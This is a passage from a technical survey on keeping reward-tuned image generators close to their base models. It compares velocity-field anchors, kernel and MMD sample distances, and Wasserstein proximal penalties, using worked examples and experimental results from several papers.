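In a deterministic flow, any difference in velocity makes the path divergence infinite, but the squared difference still limits how far the outputs can move. The proof by Fan and colleagues follows two samples that start from the same noise:

1. Let a(t) be the sample's position under the tuned model, b(t) its position under the base model, and D(t) the distance between them. At the start, D(0) = 0.
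2. The difference a − b changes at the rate v_tuned(a, t) − v_base(b, t). Adding and subtracting v_base(a, t) splits this into [v_tuned(a, t) − v_base(a, t)] + [v_base(a, t) − v_base(b, t)].
3. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the base field, meaning that the base velocities at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points. The second bracket is then at most L·D. With δ(t) for the length of the first bracket, D grows at a rate of at most δ + L·D.
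4. Multiplying by e^(−Lt) and integrating gives D(1) ≤ ∫₀¹ e^(L(1−t)) δ(t) dt, which is at most e^L ∫₀¹ δ(t) dt.
5. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so D(1)² ≤ e^(2L) ∫₀¹ δ(t)² dt.
6. Pairing the outputs that came from the same noise is one way to pair the two distributions. W2 uses the cheapest pairing, so it cannot be larger.

Averaging over the starting noise gives

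W2(tuned, base)² ≤ e^(2L) · E ∫₀¹ ‖v_tuned(a(t), t) − v_base(a(t), t)‖² dt.

The factor e^(2L) is 7.4 for L = 1 and about 22,000 for L = 5. At L = 5, the penalty must be below 0.000045 to guarantee a W2 distance of less than 1. A more careful fourth step replaces the factor with (e^(2L) − 1)/(2L), which is 3.2 for L = 1 and about 2,200 for L = 5, so the bound is still loose for large L.

Part of the problem is that L measures only how steep the field is. A field that pulls neighbouring samples together shrinks early errors, while one that spreads them apart magnifies them, and both can have the same L. In the one-dimensional examples below, the tuned velocity is always the base velocity plus 0.1, so the penalty is 0.01 in every row:

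| Base velocity | L | Squared W2 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −x | 1 | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| x | 1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| −5x | 5 | 0.0004 | 220 |
| 5x | 5 | 8.7 | 220 |

Fan and colleagues do not estimate L for their models, and their loss leaves out the factor e^(2L). The theorem therefore explains why reducing the penalty should help, but gives no usable limit on the distance. In *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) restate the bound, apply the same penalty to Stable Diffusion 3, and also call it Wasserstein regularization.

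Training also evaluates the penalty at different points from those in the theorem. The bound uses positions a(t) on the tuned model's own flow, whereas step 3 of the training procedure mixes fresh noise into a finished image. Fan and colleagues treat the average penalty as equal over both sets of points, but this is only guaranteed if the tuned model's intermediate samples have the same distribution as its re-noised images. In the extreme case of a flow that leaves standard normal noise where it is, the samples halfway through have a standard deviation of 1, while the re-noised outputs have one of 0.71. The gap should be small for a model that has fitted its own outputs well, and larger while the model is changing quickly. Text-to-image samplers also usually follow a guided velocity, which the penalty on the raw prediction does not directly control.

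### What repeated reward weighting does without an anchor

Fan and colleagues prove that their training loop needs some restraint. A model that learns perfectly from samples of a distribution q, each weighted by w(x), generates images in proportion to w(x)·q(x). If q is the base model and w(x) = exp(τ·r(x)), this is the tilted distribution with β = 1/τ.

A single round of training on the base model's samples therefore reaches the optimum of a KL-penalised objective without an explicit penalty. Anil and colleagues prove that rejection sampling, which trains on the best of the base model's samples (such as the top few in each batch), also implicitly solves the KL-penalised problem, but for a reshaped reward.

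The trouble starts when the next round trains on the tuned model's own outputs. The second round multiplies by w again, and after N rounds the distribution is

p_N(x) ∝ w(x)^N · q(x) = exp(Nτ·r(x)) · q(x).

After N rounds, the tilt is as strong as if β had fallen to 1/(Nτ). In the bird example with τ = 1, parrots make up 23% of outputs after one round, 86% after four and 99.96% after ten. If we divide every weight by the largest one, the images with the highest reward keep a relative weight of 1, while every other image has a ratio below 1, whose N-th power goes to zero as N grows. The model therefore ends up producing only the image with the highest reward or, if several tie, only those images, with their base odds relative to each other unchanged.

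The collapse comes from running the update for too long, not from training errors, because the theorem assumes perfect learning in every round. Stopping early has the same effect as choosing a larger β.

The theory for the anchored loop is much weaker. Fan and colleagues give a formula in which each round also multiplies an image's probability by exp(−c·d(x)), where c is proportional to α and d(x) is the squared velocity difference at noisy versions of that image. Their derivation assumes that training reweights images by the exponential of their negative loss, which regression does not do in general.

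The problem appears in the first round, when the tuned model starts as a copy of the base model. Since d is zero everywhere, the formula predicts that the anchor has no effect. But the anchor does have an effect if the base velocities match the base model's own outputs. In that case, v_base is the average of u at each noisy point, and pulling towards it is equivalent to training on the base model's samples with an extra weight of α. Each image then has a total weight of w + α instead of w. In the bird example with τ = α = 1, the first round takes parrots to 17%, compared with 23% without the anchor. The anchor slows the update, but experiments are needed to show whether it prevents collapse over many rounds.

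### The evidence for ORW-CFM-W2

The first test used a small model that generates handwritten digits like those in the MNIST dataset. The reward was a classifier's probability that the digit was even minus its probability that it was odd, so the maximum was 1. Fan and colleagues set τ = 10 and varied α from 0 to 0.8. Their learning curves show rewards close to the maximum in every run. In their sample images, the unanchored model produces repetitive digits and the models with larger α produce more varied ones, but they report no measure of diversity for this test.

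In the second test, a CIFAR-10 model learned to produce images that compress to small files. Fan and colleagues set τ to 1 and varied α from 0 to 1. As α rose, the final reward fell and the model stayed closer to its base. However, the plot axis labelled W2 distance shows an estimate of the upper bound, which the loss penalises. The fall in this estimate confirms that α works as a control, but it isn't independent evidence that the images stayed close to the base model's. Measuring the Fréchet distance to the base model's samples would have tested that.

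The Stable Diffusion 3 ablation is the only one of these tests with numbers for both reward and variety. The reward was the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Fan and colleagues added the anchor, with α = 1, to their own method and to two others that train on self-generated images, RAFT and ReFT. They measured diversity as the average distance between the CLIP feature vectors of generated images, and averaged all scores over 64 samples:

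| Method | CLIP score, no anchor | CLIP score, anchor | Diversity, no anchor | Diversity, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.69 | – | 4.78 | – |
| ORW-CFM | 33.63 | 35.46 | 3.47 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 30.88 | 2.05 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 32.03 | 3.26 | 3.63 |

The anchor increased both reward and diversity for all three methods, so lower rewards cannot explain the gain in diversity. It recovered 56% of the diversity lost with ORW-CFM, 28% with RAFT and 24% with ReFT.

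The higher rewards are surprising because a stronger anchor lowered the reward in the CIFAR-10 test. One possible explanation is that the unanchored models collapsed early onto mediocre images and stopped finding better ones.

The diversity score uses the same network as the reward, so tuning a model to raise its CLIP reward may also have changed how far apart CLIP places its images. The table doesn't report variation between training runs, and 64 images is a small sample. The remaining results are images. For the prompt "a cat in the sky", the unanchored models drew nearly identical images and the anchored ones drew more varied scenes. Other image grids cover spatial relations, combinations of colours, and three alternative rewards. None of the experiments tested skills outside the reward or measured drift from the base model separately from the penalty.

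### When the penalty is high but the outputs are unchanged

A velocity penalty can be large even when the tuned model has the same output distribution as the base model. Suppose the base model leaves two-dimensional standard normal noise where it is, and the tuned model rotates every point half a turn around the centre. The rotation changes which noise leads to which output but not the distribution of outputs, so the KL divergence and the W2 distance between the two models' outputs are both zero. But the average squared velocity during the half turn is 2π² ≈ 19.7, which gives the same penalty as shifting every output by 4.4 standard deviations.

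How much this matters depends on the training method. Reward-weighted regression pulls the velocities towards straight lines between noise and images, so it does little to push a model towards such a rotation. Methods that send the reward's gradient back through the sampler don't have that pull, and may be more likely to cause needless changes that the velocity anchor then penalises. Passaro and colleagues keep the anchor because it stabilises training and limits drift, but add a second term that acts directly on the generated images.

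### When the penalty is low but the outputs have drifted

The opposite failure is more serious. Suppose the base model produces two pictures equally often and the tuned model produces only the first. Distances are in units of the noise's standard deviation, and both models' velocities exactly match their outputs:

| Distance between the pictures | Penalty, equal time weights | Penalty, weight t/(1 − t) | Squared W2 |
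|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.69 | 50 |
| 100 | 51 | 0.69 | 5,000 |

The models disagree only early in sampling, while a noisy sample could still become either picture. Once a sample is clearly heading for the first picture, both models give it the same velocity. The period of disagreement is shorter when the pictures are farther apart, so the equally weighted penalty grows in proportion to the distance, while squared W2 grows with the square of the distance. The time-weighted penalty equals KL(tuned, base), so it stays at log 2 at any distance. The W2 bound does not help here either, because the base field becomes infinitely steep between the two pictures as t approaches 1, which makes L infinite.

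The logged penalty can look even more reassuring. Image models often work in a compressed latent space, where two images that differ by about 1 in each of 65,536 coordinates are 256 apart. If the tuned model stopped generating one of them, the equally weighted penalty would be about 130, but code that averages squared differences over coordinates, as many implementations do, would report 0.002.

The penalty misses lost pictures because it averages over the tuned model's own samples, which no longer include them. The samples do include any new picture the model makes, and the two models' velocities are likely to differ on noisy versions of it. Passaro and colleagues describe an alternative called DDRL, which trains the tuned model to fit real data or samples from the pretrained model. This approximates the KL divergence in the other direction, and in the two-picture example it would keep showing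 the tuned model the missing picture.

Developers who keep the standard penalty can at least check it with the last step of the W2 proof, by running both models from the same starting noises and averaging the squared distances between the paired outputs. This average is an upper bound on squared W2, and it needs neither the factor e^(2L) nor any assumption about re-noised points. It requires a full sampling run for each model, and it would still count the harmless half turn as a change, with a value of 8. But in the two-picture example, with an accurate sampler, it would equal squared W2, which is 50 at a distance of 10 and 5,000 at a distance of 100. The comparison also works for one-step generators.

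## Feature-space and kernel distances between samples

Sample-based anchors compare the tuned model's finished images with the base model's, whereas a velocity anchor constrains how the model produces its images. Sample-based anchors therefore also suit one-step generators. Most of them use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two samples are, usually from the distance between their feature vectors. Some methods use the comparison to compute where each sample should move, and others turn it into a bonus or penalty for each sample.

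### A pull towards nearby base samples

Jiang and colleagues call their method for one-step generators Drifting Preference Optimization. It uses the reward only to rank images, so the reward does not need a gradient. One training step works on a single prompt:

1. The tuned model draws 24 images, and the frozen base model draws 24 from the same noise vectors.
2. A feature map turns each image into a vector. The default map is a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of its input, which reads the generator's compressed latents.
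3. The reward ranks the tuned model's images. The training code draws 12 pairs of them and puts the better image of each pair on a list of winners and the other on a list of losers.
4. For each tuned image, with features z, the code averages the winners' features and the losers' features, giving more weight to those near z. The winners' average minus the losers' average is the preference direction.
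5. The code averages the base model's images and the tuned model's images in the same way. The base average minus the tuned average is the pull.
6. The target is z* = z + η · (preference + λ · pull), where η sets the step size and λ the strength of the anchor. The code treats z* as a constant and trains the generator to reduce ‖z − z*‖².

In a made-up case with one feature, z = 2. The nearby winners average 2.6 and the nearby losers 1.8, so the preference direction is 2.6 − 1.8 = +0.8. The nearby base samples average 1.5 and the nearby tuned samples 1.9, so the pull is 1.5 − 1.9 = −0.4. With η = 1 and λ = 0.5, the target is 2 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 2.6.

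With a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the pull divided by σ² is the gradient of log q(z) − log p(z), where q and p are the base and tuned feature distributions, each blurred by the kernel. Moving samples in this direction lowers KL(tuned, base) fastest. The method therefore estimates the gradient of a KL penalty from samples alone, without computing the penalty.

### The pull does not grow with distance

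The pull toward the base model in Drifting Preference Optimization does not grow with distance as it would under an ordinary squared penalty, because the training code normalises it. The code first divides all features by a typical distance within the batch, then computes the pull at several kernel widths and rescales each result to a root mean square of 1 over the batch. The preference direction goes through the same steps, so the balance between the two depends mainly on λ, however far the tuned model is from the base model.

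If the preference and the pull point in opposite directions and λ is below 1, the preference outweighs the pull at every distance. The length of the run and the learning rate then limit drift more than the anchor does. Small differences also receive the full pull, because the rescaling enlarges them unless they are below a tiny threshold.

The pull can still vary between images in a batch, because the code multiplies each image's pull by its total kernel weight on the base samples. A Gaussian kernel gives almost no weight to distant samples, so an isolated image of a new kind can receive less pull than an ordinary one unless the kernel is wide.

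### What the pull changed in tests

Jiang and colleagues tested the pull on SD-Turbo, a one-step text-to-image model, with PickScore as the reward. They also tried a perceptual loss, which ties each tuned image to the base model's image from the same noise. The base model's scores on the same prompts come from another of their tables:

| Model | PickScore | CLIP score | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
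| Base model | 21.88 | 26.47 | 6.054 | 35.80 |
| Tuned, no anchor | 23.55 | 25.88 | 6.603 | 34.85 |
| Tuned, perceptual loss | 23.42 | 25.98 | 6.455 | 34.90 |
| Tuned, pull towards base samples | 23.49 | 26.22 | 6.485 | 35.07 |

The pull lowered PickScore by 0.06 points, about 4% of the gain from tuning. Tuning without an anchor lowered the CLIP score and HPSv2, another learned measure of preference. The pull recovered 58% of the loss in CLIP score and 23% of the loss in HPSv2. This is some evidence that the pull protects qualities the reward does not measure, though the differences are small and the table does not show how much results vary between training runs.

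All four columns contain scores for individual images. The ablation reports neither a distance from the base model's samples nor the variety among images for the same prompt, so it does not show whether the anchor reduced drift. A small loss of reward could mean that the anchor is efficient or that it is too weak to matter.

The choice of feature map had a much larger effect. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's features with the raw latents, the aesthetic score fell from about 6.5 to 4.543, far below the base model's 6.054. They conclude that the method needs a space in which nearby points are images with similar content. However, the method computed both the preference direction and the pull in the same feature space, so the failure could have come from either.

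On SDXL-Turbo, using features from the base model's own hidden states raised PickScore by 0.66 after 100 steps, compared with 0.48 for a separate masked autoencoder and 0.42 for DINOv2, also a separate encoder. This comparison again measured only the reward, and the features that speed up learning may not be the best for limiting drift.

### Turning a distance into a reward for each sample

Passaro and colleagues take a different approach, which they call Distributional Functional Rewards. They calculate how much each generated image adds to the distance between the tuned and base models, and subtract that amount from the image's reward. Their main choice of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. In the form they use, its square is

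M(p, q) = E‖x − y‖ᵇ − ½E‖x − x′‖ᵇ − ½E‖y − y′‖ᵇ,

where x and x′ are independent samples from the tuned model p, y and y′ are independent samples from the base model q, and the exponent b is between 0 and 2. M is zero only if the two distributions are equal. At b = 2, it would reduce to the squared distance between their means and ignore everything else.

To find one image's contribution, suppose that training makes output x more likely by a small amount ε:

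1. The first average rises by ε · E‖x − y‖ᵇ, since x now appears slightly more often among the tuned samples.
2. The second average contains the tuned model twice, so it rises by 2ε · E‖x − x′‖ᵇ. The factor of ½ in front cancels the 2.
3. The third average does not involve the tuned model and stays the same.

Leaving out terms in ε² and a constant that is the same for every x, M changes by ε · (E‖x − y‖ᵇ − E‖x − x′‖ᵇ). The reward for output x is the negative of the bracket:

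s(x) = E‖x − x′‖ᵇ − E‖x − y‖ᵇ.

An image therefore earns more if it is far from the tuned model's other images and close to the base model's images.

Suppose the tuned model produces the values 2, 2, 2 and 0, the base model produces 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the exponent b is 1. The tuned sample at 0 has an average distance of 2 from the other three tuned samples and 1.5 from the base samples, so its reward is +0.5. Each tuned sample at 2 has an average distance of 0.67 from the other tuned samples and 1 from the base samples, so its reward is −0.33. Training therefore makes the rare 0 more likely and the repeated 2 less likely. With b = 1.75, the value used in the experiments, the rewards are similar, at +0.56 and −0.22.

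In training, the tuned model draws 24 images per prompt. The code computes s for each image, subtracts the group's average, multiplies the result by a weight λ and adds it to the image's normalised task reward. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. No gradient passes through the distance, so the method works with rewards that have no gradient. But the update is a reward-weighted regression on velocities, so it does not apply directly to one-step generators.

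### The Fréchet and DreamSim versions

The same calculation works for other distances. For the Fréchet distance, with f for the feature vector of x and μ and Σ as before, the reward is

s(x) = −2(μ_p − μ_q)·f − (f − μ_p)ᵀ G (f − μ_p),

with G = I − Σ_q^½ (Σ_q^½ Σ_p Σ_q^½)^(−½) Σ_q^½.

The first part penalises images that move the average away from the base model's, and the second part corrects the spread. With a single feature, G is 1 − σ_q/σ_p, which is negative if the tuned model varies too little, so unusual images get a higher reward. In the example with four samples, the means are equal and G is −0.29. After subtracting the group's average, the sample at 0 gets +0.44 and each sample at 2 gets −0.15. With the maximum mean discrepancy and b = 1, these figures are +0.63 and −0.21.

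For DreamSim diversity, the reward is

s(x) = −z(x)·E[z(x′)],

where z is the scaled DreamSim feature vector, as before. An image earns more if it looks unlike the tuned model's other images for the same prompt. This reward does not involve the base model at all. In the bird example, where the three pictures have feature vectors at right angles, each picture's reward is the negative of its probability. Under the base model itself, a sparrow gets −0.60, a crow −0.30 and a parrot −0.10. The term would therefore push even an untouched base model towards equal numbers of each bird. The rewards from the other two distances are the same for every image when the tuned and base distributions are equal, so they leave such a model alone.

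All three terms move the optimum. Passaro and colleagues keep a KL penalty of strength β in their objective, and the best distribution then satisfies

p(x) ∝ q(x) · exp((r(x) + λ · s(x)) / β).

Since s depends on p, the formula has to be solved for p. In the bird example with β = 0.25 and a DreamSim weight of λ = 0.25, parrots make up 76% of the outputs at the optimum, compared with 86% in the tilted distribution. Sparrows are 1.9 times as common as crows, down from twice as common.

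Rewards of this kind can only change the probability of images the model still produces. If the tuned model never draws a crow, it never receives the bonus for drawing one.

### Lost modes and new modes

The maximum mean discrepancy is much more sensitive to lost variety than to rare new kinds of output. Suppose the tuned model p samples from the base distribution q with probability 1 − ε and from a new mode m with probability ε. Then M(p, q) = ε² · M(m, q), so a mode that makes up 5% of the outputs gives a penalty of only 0.0025 · M(m, q). If the tuned model instead loses one of the base model's two equally likely modes, M(p, q) is a quarter of the distance between those modes.

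For normal distributions 6 apart, the penalty for losing half the outputs is therefore exactly 100 times the penalty for adding a new mode with a 5% share, whatever the exponent. KL(tuned, base) is almost the same for both changes, at 0.69 and 0.70.

The rewards for single images have the same weakness. If one image in a group of 24 is far from all the others, it is about equally far from the tuned model's images and the base model's images. The two terms then nearly cancel, while the DreamSim term rewards the image.

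A velocity anchor increases when the model produces new images but can stay small when the model stops producing old ones, which is a good reason to combine it with the maximum mean discrepancy, as Passaro and colleagues do.

### Tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5

Passaro and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks, GenEval and drawing legible text. Their baseline was RAM, a reward-weighted regression method with a velocity anchor of strength β. They ran RAM with several values of β, then added each of the three terms to a RAM run. They compared the runs at matched reward, with three seeds each, and measured FID to images generated by the base model.

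| Method | FID at GenEval 0.95 | Diversity at 0.95 | FID at 0.96 | Diversity at 0.96 | Time to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.302 | – | – | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 114.3 | 0.155 | – | – | – |
| RAM, β = 1 | 132.9 | 0.163 | not reached | not reached | 1.00 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 117.0 | 0.170 | 119.9 | 0.174 | 0.91 |
| RAM, β = 3 | 113.2 | 0.184 | not reached | not reached | 1.19 |
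| RAM, β = 2, with maximum mean discrepancy | 111.2 | 0.200 | 110.8 | 0.196 | 1.27 |
| RAM, β = 2, with Fréchet distance | 111.0 | 0.199 | 112.0 | 0.193 | 1.47 |
| RAM, β = 2, with DreamSim | 114.6 | 0.218 | 114.5 | 0.225 | 1.29 |

Times are relative to RAM with β = 1, and the Flow-GRPO row reports a single published checkpoint. "Not reached" means at least one seed fell short.

At a reward of 0.95, models tuned with the new terms still lost 28% to 34% of the base model's diversity, which fell from 0.302 to between 0.199 and 0.218. In the two RAM runs, with β at 2 and 3, it fell to between 0.170 and 0.184. The new terms recovered 13% to 29% of the diversity lost in the better RAM run.

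Some loss of diversity is inevitable as the model makes fewer mistakes on the task's prompts. But diversity also fell on DrawBench, a separate set of prompts, where that loss was not needed to raise the reward. Diversity was 0.274 in the base model, 0.214 for RAM with β = 3, and between 0.224 and 0.233 with the new terms.

The evidence on FID depends on the threshold. At 0.95, the small differences from RAM with β = 3 are within the variation between seeds. At 0.96, RAM reached the threshold on every seed only with β = 2, and the new terms lowered its FID by 5 to 9 points, more than the variation between seeds.

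Raising β further did not help RAM. With β = 4, every run peaked below 0.95 between steps 170 and 240 and then declined. This is the best argument for adding a second term, since a stronger velocity anchor could not have done the same job.

On the text task, the base model's diversity was 0.258. At a reward of 0.96, the best RAM run had a diversity of 0.192 and an FID of 136.8. With the Fréchet term, these were 0.213 and 121.5; with maximum mean discrepancy, 0.197 and 124.9; and with DreamSim, 0.224 and 136.1. The DreamSim term thus increased diversity but brought the model hardly any closer to the base. On DrawBench, it raised diversity above the base model's (0.281 versus 0.274), which fits the fact that it rewards variety for its own sake.

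The terms added little to the time per training step, about 9% for the maximum mean discrepancy and at most 3% for the other two. The maximum mean discrepancy compares latents directly, so it needs no pretrained encoder, and it needs only eight base images per prompt. The Fréchet version uses three encoders and statistics from 28,800 base images, but its FID was about the same.

Raw latents worked here after failing badly for Jiang and colleagues, probably because Passaro and colleagues use the distance only to score finished images, and train on complete images that the model itself produced. Jiang and colleagues move each image towards a target built from averages of other images, and an average of raw latents may not correspond to any realistic picture.

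Passaro and colleagues also tracked RAM with β = 1 throughout training. In the first 30 steps, diversity on the GenEval prompts fell from 0.302 to 0.179, while ImageReward, a learned preference score, rose from 0.84 to 1.12. Most of the diversity loss happened early and did not show up in ImageReward, so developers would need to measure diversity from the first few dozen steps to catch it.

All these runs kept the velocity anchor, so the results show that adding a distance between samples is useful, but not that the distance could replace the anchor.

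### Using the pull with a reward gradient

One-step generators have no velocity anchor, so a sample-based anchor must keep them close to the base model by itself. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) introduce a method that does this, FAV, in *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference*. FAV moves each generated sample towards nearby base samples, up the reward's gradient and away from other generated samples, then trains the generator to reproduce the moved samples. These three movements come from Stein variational gradient descent, which moves a set of samples towards a target distribution. FAV's target is the tilted distribution, with the base distribution blurred by the kernel.

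Lee and colleagues tuned four fast generators of ImageNet pictures for a higher aesthetic score, using four seeds for each. They compared FAV with DRaFT, which follows the reward's gradient directly, at similar aesthetic scores. DreamSim diversity fell in every case, but less with FAV:

| Generator | Base model | DRaFT | FAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Drifting model | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
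| Inductive moment matching | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| iMeanFlow | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

FAV's final aesthetic score was slightly higher than DRaFT's for all four generators, so weaker tuning does not explain the difference. However, FAV also pushes generated samples away from each other, and this repulsion, rather than the pull towards base samples, may account for part of the gain. The evaluation also used the same 32 image classes as training.

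The pull is computed from only 16 generated and 16 base images per class or prompt. The proof that the method reaches the right target requires the kernel width σ to shrink while N · σᵈ grows without limit, where N is the number of base samples and d the number of dimensions. In 10 dimensions, halving σ requires more than 1,024 times as many samples, and image features usually have hundreds of dimensions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that working in feature space does not fully remove this error.

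A narrow kernel also barely corrects the proportions of different kinds of image. Suppose the base model produces 0 and 6 equally often, while the tuned model produces 0 three quarters of the time. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, a tuned sample at 0 gives samples at 6 almost no weight, so the pull on it is less than 0.0000001. The maximum mean discrepancy doesn't have this problem because it compares samples at all distances. With b = 1 and the tuned samples 0, 0, 0 and 6, the sample at 6 gets +3 and each sample at 0 gets −1.

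### Changes the feature map ignores

If a feature map gives two images the same vector, replacing one with the other adds no penalty. For example, if a map records a bird's species but not the direction it faces, the tuned model could draw every bird facing left and the anchor would stay at zero. Jiang and colleagues list counting, layout, typography and fine-grained identity as attributes that a map may fail to encode. They worry that such omissions make the preference direction unreliable, but the omissions also weaken the pull toward the base model.

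The gap matters most if the anchor and the reward share a network. FAV uses the reward model's vision backbone as its feature map, so that nearby samples are similar in ways that affect the reward. For the aesthetic reward, this backbone is a CLIP network. If an image with visible artifacts has the same CLIP features as a good picture, it gets the same high aesthetic score, and the anchor also fails to distinguish the two.

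In another experiment, Lee and colleagues tuned a text-to-image model to avoid unsafe images, using an unsafe-image classifier as both the reward and the feature map. Detecting unsafe images requires little ability to distinguish one harmless subject from another, so the anchor may do little to preserve those subjects.

Pooling across prompts creates a similar gap. The Fréchet term of Passaro and colleagues uses the average features over all prompts and the spread within each prompt, because 24 images are too few to estimate a full covariance for each prompt. A model could therefore swap the usual backgrounds of two prompts without changing either statistic, and the GenEval reward does not check backgrounds.

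A small change can be hard to detect from the distance between raw latents, even though every coordinate counts toward that distance. Suppose two unrelated images differ by about 1 in each of 65,536 latent coordinates, so they are about 256 apart. If tuning doubles the squared difference in 1% of the coordinates, the distance rises only to about 257.3. Ordinary variation between images could easily hide damage to a small face or a line of text.

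Before training, developers can check whether a feature map captures an attribute they want to preserve. They can take pairs of images that differ only in that attribute and compare the feature distance within those pairs with the distance between ordinary images for the same prompt. If changing the attribute barely changes the features, they need a different map or a separate test for that attribute.

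### Comparing image by image

A simpler anchor compares the two models' outputs one noise vector at a time:

A = E‖φ(G_tuned(z)) − φ(G_base(z))‖²,

where z is the noise and φ is the feature map. Hwang and colleagues add a term of this kind to baselines in their experiments, comparing the outputs directly without a feature map. The perceptual loss in the SD-Turbo ablation also works image by image.

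This anchor needs only one image from each model, and it responds more strongly to rare changes. If 5% of the noise vectors lead to a new mode 6 units away, A is 0.05 × 6² = 1.8. The penalty is proportional to the share of changed images, not to its square. The penalty also responds to lost modes, since every noise vector that used to give a crow now gives something else.

As with the half turn, the drawback is that it penalises changes that leave the distribution of images unchanged. Suppose four noise vectors give 0, 1, 2 and 3 under the base model and 3, 2, 1 and 0 under the tuned model. Both models produce the same set of values, so the maximum mean discrepancy is zero, but A is 5.

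The SD-Turbo ablation is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of anchor. The pull towards base samples scored slightly higher than the perceptual loss on all four measures, including 23.49 against 23.42 on PickScore. Jiang and colleagues report only one setting for each anchor, so the gap may come from a difference in anchor strength. A fair test would vary both strengths and compare drift and diversity at the same reward.

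## Wasserstein proximal steps

The image-by-image anchor compares two outputs made from the same noise. W2 instead pairs samples to minimise the average squared distance between them, so it does not penalise a model for shuffling the same outputs among different noise vectors. In preference tuning, researchers use the name Wasserstein regularisation for two different penalties. One penalises the W2 distance from the base model, which limits how far the tuned model can move in total. The other penalises the W2 distance from the previous version of the tuned model, which limits each update, but many small updates can still add up to a large move.

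### The exact solution when the base model stays fixed

Suppose that training maximises

E_p[r(x)] − λ · W2(p, q)²,

where q is the base model's distribution, p is the tuned model's and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, prove that the best p comes from moving each base sample y to the point

x* = argmax over x of r(x) − λ‖x − y‖².

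Because W2² is a minimum over pairings, maximising the whole objective means choosing a destination x for every base sample y. Each choice adds r(x) − λ‖x − y‖² to the average. The tuned distribution can take any shape, so the choice for one sample does not restrict the choice for another, and the best plan picks each destination separately. This rule, called a proximal map, moves each sample toward higher reward while penalising the squared distance it moves.

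The penalty on each sample is λ times the squared distance it moves, so a sample moves only if the gain in reward covers the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.01, no sample moves farther than 10 units.

Moitra and colleagues compare this solution with the KL optimum on a base distribution with two equally common modes, centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.7. The reward is −0.15(x − 2)², which is highest at 2. With λ = 0.15, the proximal map is x* = 1 + y/2. Working out both optima gives:

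| Distribution | Share of left mode | Centre of left mode | Centre of right mode | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | −2 | 2 | −1.27 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 11% | −1.49 | 2 | −0.26 |
| Squared W2 penalty, λ = 0.15 | 50% | 0 | 2 | −0.32 |

The KL and W2 optima have similar rewards, but the KL optimum makes the left mode rare and leaves it close to its old position. The W2 optimum keeps half the probability in each mode but moves the left mode to 0, where the base density is only about 3% of its peak.

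The shares stay the same only while the penalty for moving between modes is larger than the difference in reward. In the bird example, the parrot picture is 10 units from the others and its reward is one point higher, so the penalty for turning a sparrow into a parrot is 100λ. If λ is above 0.01, no sparrow or crow changes, but if λ is slightly below 0.01, all of them become parrots. With a KL penalty, the share of parrots would rise gradually as λ decreases.

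### Grey backgrounds and missing ones

Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, describe how the W2 solution can produce samples outside the data distribution. Suppose the base model generates handwritten digits like those in MNIST, white on black, and the reward is average brightness. Each of the 784 pixels has the same effect on the reward, so the proximal map brightens every pixel by the same amount. The black background turns grey, and the difference in brightness between the strokes and the background stays the same.

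The Wasserstein penalty for adding a uniform grey to MNIST images is tiny. Raising their average brightness from about 0.13 to 0.176 this way adds roughly 0.045 to every pixel, which gives a squared distance of about 1.6, compared with a typical squared distance of about 100 between two unrelated digits. A KL penalty would be enormous, because the base model does not generate grey backgrounds.

This problem is worse with a learned reward. The standard way to make an adversarial example, an input that fools a network but looks almost unchanged to a person, is to search near an image for a small change that raises the network's score. Squared pixel distance barely penalizes such changes, so a model can severely hack the reward while its W2 penalty stays small.

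A KL penalty avoids the grey background but can change which digits the model draws. Beyler and Bach trained their digit model with adjoint matching, an existing method that targets the tilted distribution. At an average brightness of 0.176, 18.0% of its digits were zeros and only 3.4% were ones, although one is the most common digit in MNIST, at about 11%. Zeros typically have more white pixels than ones, so the model could raise the reward by drawing more zeros. The KL optimum includes this shift, but a developer who wanted brighter strokes would lose most of the ones.

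The distance between the modes makes no difference to a KL penalty. In another example from Beyler and Bach, two equally common modes have the same average height but different vertical variances, 0.25 and 0.5, and the reward favours points near the horizontal axis. With a reward weight of 10, the tilted distribution gives the narrower mode 57% of the probability, however far apart the modes are. A W2 penalty would pull each sample towards the axis and leave each mode with 50% of the probability.

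Their own method keeps a KL penalty on the sampling path but makes it much stronger early on, when the model determines which digit it will draw. At a brightness of 0.180, the model tuned this way produced 10.5% zeros and 9.1% ones. So a developer can protect the digits' shares without W2, at least for a multi-step model where coarse features appear before details.

### From the proximal map to a trained model

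Applying the proximal map directly means solving an optimisation problem for each sample. Moitra and colleagues show that this is easy for concave rewards, which have no separate peaks to search, but that sampling from the KL-tilted distribution is intractable for some of them. For some convex rewards, the W2 problem is intractable instead. Neural network rewards are generally neither concave nor convex, so a local search may not find the best destination.

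In *WTF?!*, Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that the solution also has a practical drawback, because it is a second map that has to run after the base model. They replace squared W2 with the smallest penalty for steering the base flow from its starting noise to the new output. The penalty is half the squared difference between the tuned and base velocities, added up along the tuned model's path. This is close to the velocity-field anchor, but it is evaluated at the points the tuned model visits.

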